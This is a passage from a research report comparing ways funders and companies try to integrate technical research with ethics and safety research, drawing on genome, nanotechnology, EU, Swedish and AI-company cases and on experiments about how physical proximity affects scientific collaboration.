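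Teams inside a company also lose independence. An employer can cut a team's computing power, move its leader or set a threshold that its next model is unlikely to cross. It also decides which questions are part of the job. Claude's constitution sets out how Claude should behave, but it was written by employees of a company whose business is building Claude, and they are unlikely to be asked to examine at length whether the company should stop building it.

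Independence is most important when safety and profit conflict, and the GPT-6.1 decision is little evidence of what happens then. The Superalignment team's computing budget is better evidence, because keeping the promise of 20% would have taken a great deal from other work, and by most accounts OpenAI didn't keep it. Sharing an employer seems to be enough for integration when a company needs the problem solved to sell its product. Otherwise, ethics and safety staff need a rule that their managers cannot easily change, or support from people the company does not pay.

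OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test Astra. These outside testers could find problems that employees had missed or felt unable to press, but OpenAI chose the organisations and kept the power to decide whether to release it.

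## Which mechanisms produced integration, and at what cost

The eight cases differ in how funders or managers separated the money, what they required, and what happened. The table gives the highest degree of integration that the evidence supports for each case.

| Case | How funding was separated | What the rules required | Highest degree shown | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US genome programme | A set-aside, spent mostly on separate grants | Nothing in most grants; an ethics component in some large studies | Changed technical decision | Moderate: detailed cases, mostly from people who ran the programme |
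| Genome Canada | One grant for both sides of each large project | Social research in every large applied project | Probably joint work | Weak: surveys and project descriptions |
| American nanotechnology and synthetic biology laboratories | Separate centres and visitors, or social researchers on the host's budget | "Activities" on societal concerns at new centres; nothing for laboratories that hosted STIR visitors | Changed technical decision, usually small | Moderate: 30 STIR studies, all with willing hosts |
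| European Union | A small separate programme, plus social partners in technical projects | Attention to RRI, and social researchers under flagged topics | Shared output | Weak: mostly counts of partners and budgets |
| Sweden's AI programmes | Two parallel programmes | A shared ethics course; joint applications in one 2026 call | Joint work | Weak: no count of joint papers |
| AI safety, ethics and capabilities research | Largely different funders | Nothing | Changed technical decision, in fairness research | Moderate on the separation, weak on the influence |
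| AI grants | One fund for both sides, or a review attached to technical grants | Stanford: a review before payment; Vienna: mixed teams | Changed technical decision, by researchers' own account | Weak: one small survey |
| AI companies | Separate teams and budgets under one employer | Safety tests and thresholds before release | Changed technical decision | Strong that decisions changed, though mostly from the companies' own reports |

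Technical decisions changed in five of the cases. Rules were a major cause at OpenAI and probably at Stanford, but the laboratories that hosted STIR visitors volunteered, and computer scientists began working on fairness without any funder requiring it. Genome Canada and the EU had rules covering far more research, but neither has clearly shown that its rules changed a technical decision.

None of the eight cases compares similar groups with and without a rule, so the table can't separate the effect of a rule from the effects of the people and subjects involved. Some studies of collaboration among scientists come closer to such a comparison, but they test milder measures than most of the rules in the table.

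### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at Harvard in early 2012. The university was offering up to $800,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, and every application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening events. The 402 participants were mostly imaging specialists and clinicians from Harvard's hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned each night's attendees to four rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them, and then the two halves swapped.

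Two people who attended on the same night but sat in different rooms had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together. Sharing a room raised the chance to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. Nineteen pairs who had shared a room applied together, and about 11 would have done so at the rate for people in different rooms, so the three evenings created roughly eight extra partnerships. The estimate is imprecise, since the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 112% and the simplest version of the analysis is significant only at the 10% level.

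Participants were assigned to rooms at random, so people who already wanted to collaborate could not have chosen the same room. The experiment also suggests that a directory of names is a poor substitute for a meeting. All participants received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, but they were still more likely to apply with someone from their own room.

However, the effect came mainly from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers. For pairs in different areas, Boudreau and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to bring engineers and ethicists together with a single workshop.

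Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, examined what the meetings led to. They followed the publications of 306 participants, whose electronic badges had recorded whom they talked to, from 2013 to 2018. On average, sharing a room did not increase the number of papers that two people wrote together. The results depended on how close their fields were:

- **Partly overlapping clinical areas.** Pairs who talked wrote about 1.2 more joint papers. This group contained only 1.9% of all pairs, and the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.6.
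- **The same clinical area.** Pairs who talked wrote about one fewer joint paper. They also cited each other less, which the researchers attribute to competition.
- **Different clinical areas.** Talking made little difference to these pairs, who were 85.5% of the total.

People in the same area were therefore the most likely to apply together after meeting, but meeting did not lead them to publish more together. A funder that judges a matchmaking event by the number of joint applications could easily misjudge what the event achieved.

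### Years in the same building

Laboratories at the Jussieu campus in Paris had much longer to get to know each other. From 1997, asbestos removal forced them to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini (2018) used these moves in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* to study how new neighbours affect research. When two laboratories ended up in the same building, they became about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate as before. Collaboration was still unusual, since only 0.4% of all pairs of laboratories collaborated in a given year.

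The increase took at least two years to appear. Most of it came from pairs of laboratories that had previously used different keywords and cited different literature. Long exposure thus helped the kind of pair that had gained least from the Harvard evenings.

Catalini distinguishes between search costs, the effort of finding a suitable partner, and execution costs, the effort of doing the work together. Collaboration did not fall significantly when neighbours moved apart, which suggests that the main obstacle is finding a partner rather than doing the work together. Clancy, discussing the Paris study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly argues that people need to be near each other to form a working relationship but can continue it at a distance.

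Carrying out a joint project still takes effort, especially when partners work at different universities. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 NSF-funded projects. Projects tended to produce more new knowledge, tools and trained students if the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Better teams may both coordinate more and produce more, so the study doesn't prove that coordination caused the results. But it suggests a risk for joint calls, because the winners may split the work and then rarely talk to each other.

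### Would engineers and ethicists respond the same way?

The Harvard and Paris studies covered doctors and scientists, who mostly publish in journals and get credit for joint papers. A philosopher may need to write a book alone to win promotion, and working next to a machine-learning laboratory will not change that. The Harvard results suggest that a short meeting would do little for such distant fields. The Paris results are more encouraging, but even the least similar laboratories there were all scientific. At most, the studies probably show that engineers and ethicists need repeated contact over a long period, and the size of the effect could be very different for them.

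A shared practical problem might partly make up for the distance between fields. At Harvard, where grants were meant to bring imaging to clinical problems, imaging specialists and clinicians had good reason to work together, because the specialists knew the technology and the clinicians knew what patients needed. An imaging specialist and a clinician were more likely to apply together than two clinicians were, but two imaging specialists were even more likely to do so.

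Separately funded projects also tend to stay apart when ethics is not involved. *Research Collaborations Within and Across Disciplines in NIH-Funded Atlas Programs* (Ginda, Kong and Börner, 2026) examined 1,255 publications from three programmes that map human cells and tissues. Papers that joined two or more funded projects were rare, although many projects contributed to at least one. Groups developing technology mostly collaborated with others in the same part of their programme. These researchers shared a funder and a goal, so a low number of joint papers between ethicists and engineers does not in itself show that either side is unwilling to collaborate.

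### Is a nudge a forcing mechanism?

The Harvard scheme did have a forcing rule, that every application needed at least two people, and it also required attendance at an event. But these conditions applied equally to everyone, and the experiment measured only the effect of sharing a room. Nobody lost money by ignoring the others in the room, and in two-thirds of the applications only one team member had attended an event. Room assignment was therefore a nudge rather than a forcing mechanism in the sense used here.

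Researchers stay apart for different reasons. Some have never met, so introducing them does not override a decision they have made. If they have met and see no benefit in working together, or if their departments would penalise them for it, an introduction will achieve little. The funder then has to change the rewards or accept their decision.

The experiment doesn't show whether a nudge works when there is no grant to apply for. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, offers some evidence because it pays mainly for meetings and leaves most research costs to other funders. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024), a study of one long-running CIFAR programme, found that its members formed and maintained stronger relationships than a control group did. CIFAR chooses leading researchers, who may be unusually good at keeping up contacts, but the result still suggests that regular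 meetings can sustain collaboration without large team grants.

### What starts collaboration

Joint calls are a good way to start collaboration. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, studied Sinergia, a Swiss programme that requires scientists from different institutions to apply together. They compared 775 applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applying led people to publish with their co-applicants, and winning the grant made such papers more likely.

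This study gives unusually direct evidence about a joint call, but in about 40% of cases the applicants had already published together. It also excluded applications in the humanities and social sciences, so it is stronger evidence for joint calls in general than for joint calls between engineers and ethicists.

Embedding creates contact more reliably, but joint work still depends on the hosts' interest. A funding gate or a shared deliverable can bring in people who would never have looked for a partner. But the contact may be brief, as it is at Stanford, and contributors to an AI company's system card can write their sections separately.

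### What changes technical decisions

Gates have the clearest record of changing technical decisions. The main examples are OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability and the genome funders' guidance on DNA donors. In both cases, people with authority over the work knew what change they wanted. Gates are much less useful when reviewers can't tell a good safeguard from a well-written promise.

Embedded researchers have also changed technical decisions, mostly small ones that a scientist could make alone. The ethics researchers in HapMap achieved more, probably because they joined during the planning and the geneticists needed the cooperation of the communities they sampled.

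Joint calls have produced promising projects, such as the work on participatory budgeting in Vienna, but the cases include no confirmed technical change resulting from a joint call, possibly because nobody has checked. A shared deliverable has the most effect if the team must finish it before making the main design choices. OpenAI's system card came after those choices.

### What lasts when the money ends

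Working relationships and technical decisions may not last equally long. The Paris study suggests that relationships can survive separation, and many collaborations in CSER, the US genome-sequencing consortium, reportedly continued after its ethics requirement ended. Both findings favour embedding and long joint projects, which give people time to get to know each other. The Swiss evidence on joint calls is less conclusive, because winners' joint papers may simply report the research the grant funded.

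A review gate may have a lasting effect without creating any relationship between reviewers and engineers. If a review persuades engineers to keep data on a user's own device, that design can remain in place long after everyone has forgotten the reviewers. Similarly, the genome programme's handbook chapter on research with families could guide people who had never met its authors. The benefit of a gate or a document is less likely to last if later managers can easily reverse the decision, as Anthropic did with one of its own safety promises.

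### The costs of forcing

The general argument against forcing integration is that researchers know better than funders whether they need each other. Evidence on the difficulty of finding collaborators weakens this argument, since people can't judge partners they have never met. But a rule that requires more than an introduction has drawbacks, including some for the ethics research it is meant to support.

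Requiring collaboration can produce token compliance, because people who don't want to collaborate can do the minimum. Some projects under the EU's flagged topics had no partner from the social sciences or humanities, and even when a project has such a partner, the partner may do little. Supporters of requirements can reply that real work sometimes starts with a formality, as it did for the Stanford team that planned to predict toxic chemicals. That argument is good support for requirements that prompt researchers to think and give them a response from a knowledgeable reviewer, but weak support for rules that only count partners.

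Attaching ethics research to a project tends to narrow it to what the project needs. NIH restricted the questions in its hemochromatosis study, and Genome Canada requires questions that complement a project's goals. Voluntary collaboration can narrow research too, as when computer scientists preferred definitions of fairness that they could program. A funder can write a broader question into its rules, but narrowing is harder to avoid when the ethics budget is fixed, because each researcher assigned to improving a technology leaves one fewer to ask whether anyone should build it. Genome Canada's separate grants for broader social questions are a sensible but small response.

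Integration can make social researchers less independent. A researcher whose salary depends on a laboratory has a reason to avoid upsetting its director. A separate programme can have the same problem, as the US ethics programme did. Funders can reduce the problem by paying embedded researchers from outside the laboratory, as NSF did with the STIR visitors. This protects the researchers from dismissal, but they may still become loyal to the team. After two years in the same laboratory, an ethicist may find it hard to write that the team's project should end, so funders still need people who have never joined the team to make that judgement.

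**Administrative burden.** Joint proposals take time, and most of them fail. Ayoubi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Paula Stephan that a funded American chemist can easily spend 300 hours a year writing proposals. Their study also provides the best answer to this objection, because the Swiss applicants published more papers than similar scientists who had not applied, whether or not they won. Their average citations per paper fell, perhaps because they were entering unfamiliar fields. Funders can also ask for less, as Stanford does with a one-page statement that still has real consequences.

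Forced partnerships may also displace better ones. While the Paris laboratories were moving, they collaborated more with laboratories in the same building, but their collaboration with those elsewhere on campus fell by even more. Catalini considers this part of his analysis less conclusive because other things changed during the moves. He also found that new neighbours with dissimilar interests were more likely to produce highly cited papers, so some of the lost collaborations may have been worth giving up. The evaluations of the eight cases did not measure what engineers and ethicists would otherwise have done with the time.

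### Other explanations for success

Willing people are more likely to join a scheme and more likely to collaborate without it, which can make the scheme look more effective than it is. Before the Paris moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as laboratories in different buildings. During the moves, when laboratories had much less choice of neighbour, the difference fell to 14% and was not statistically significant. Part of the original difference probably arose because laboratories had chosen to be near their collaborators. Catalini avoided this problem in his main estimate by comparing the same pairs of laboratories before and after a move.

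The same problem affects several of the eight cases. The STIR hosts had agreed to receive a visitor, and most HapMap scientists welcomed ethics researchers before the project began. These cases are good evidence that integration is possible, but a funder should expect less from a rule that forces it on people who would have refused.

Many of the favourable accounts also come from people who ran or funded the schemes. Former directors described the US ethics programme, Fisher compiled the STIR results, and Stanford's organisers surveyed their own applicants. Evaluations by interested parties are not always favourable, however. The EU paid for the research that found its responsible-research policy largely missing from the criteria for judging proposals. The best protection against bias is a study design that could produce an unfavourable result. The centre that offered the Harvard grants also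 helped to fund the experiment, but random assignment left less room for favourable interpretation than an opinion survey would have.

Counting joint papers creates the opposite error, because it misses influence that never leads to one. Lane and colleagues used the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers to check whether scientists took up subjects from each other's earlier work. Among pairs whose research interests moderately overlapped, talking at the Harvard events raised the share of later keywords that had passed between them, from about 4% to nearly 8%. Yet these pairs did not write significantly more papers together.

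Some engineers in Sweden may have changed their work after talking with a philosopher. The 83% homophily figure for AI safety and ethics would not capture such conversations either. Surveys could identify some of them, but people forget where they got an idea. A better test would combine the Harvard method with a direct look at the technology. A funder could assign engineers and ethicists to meetings at random, then compare the engineers' technical plans before and after.
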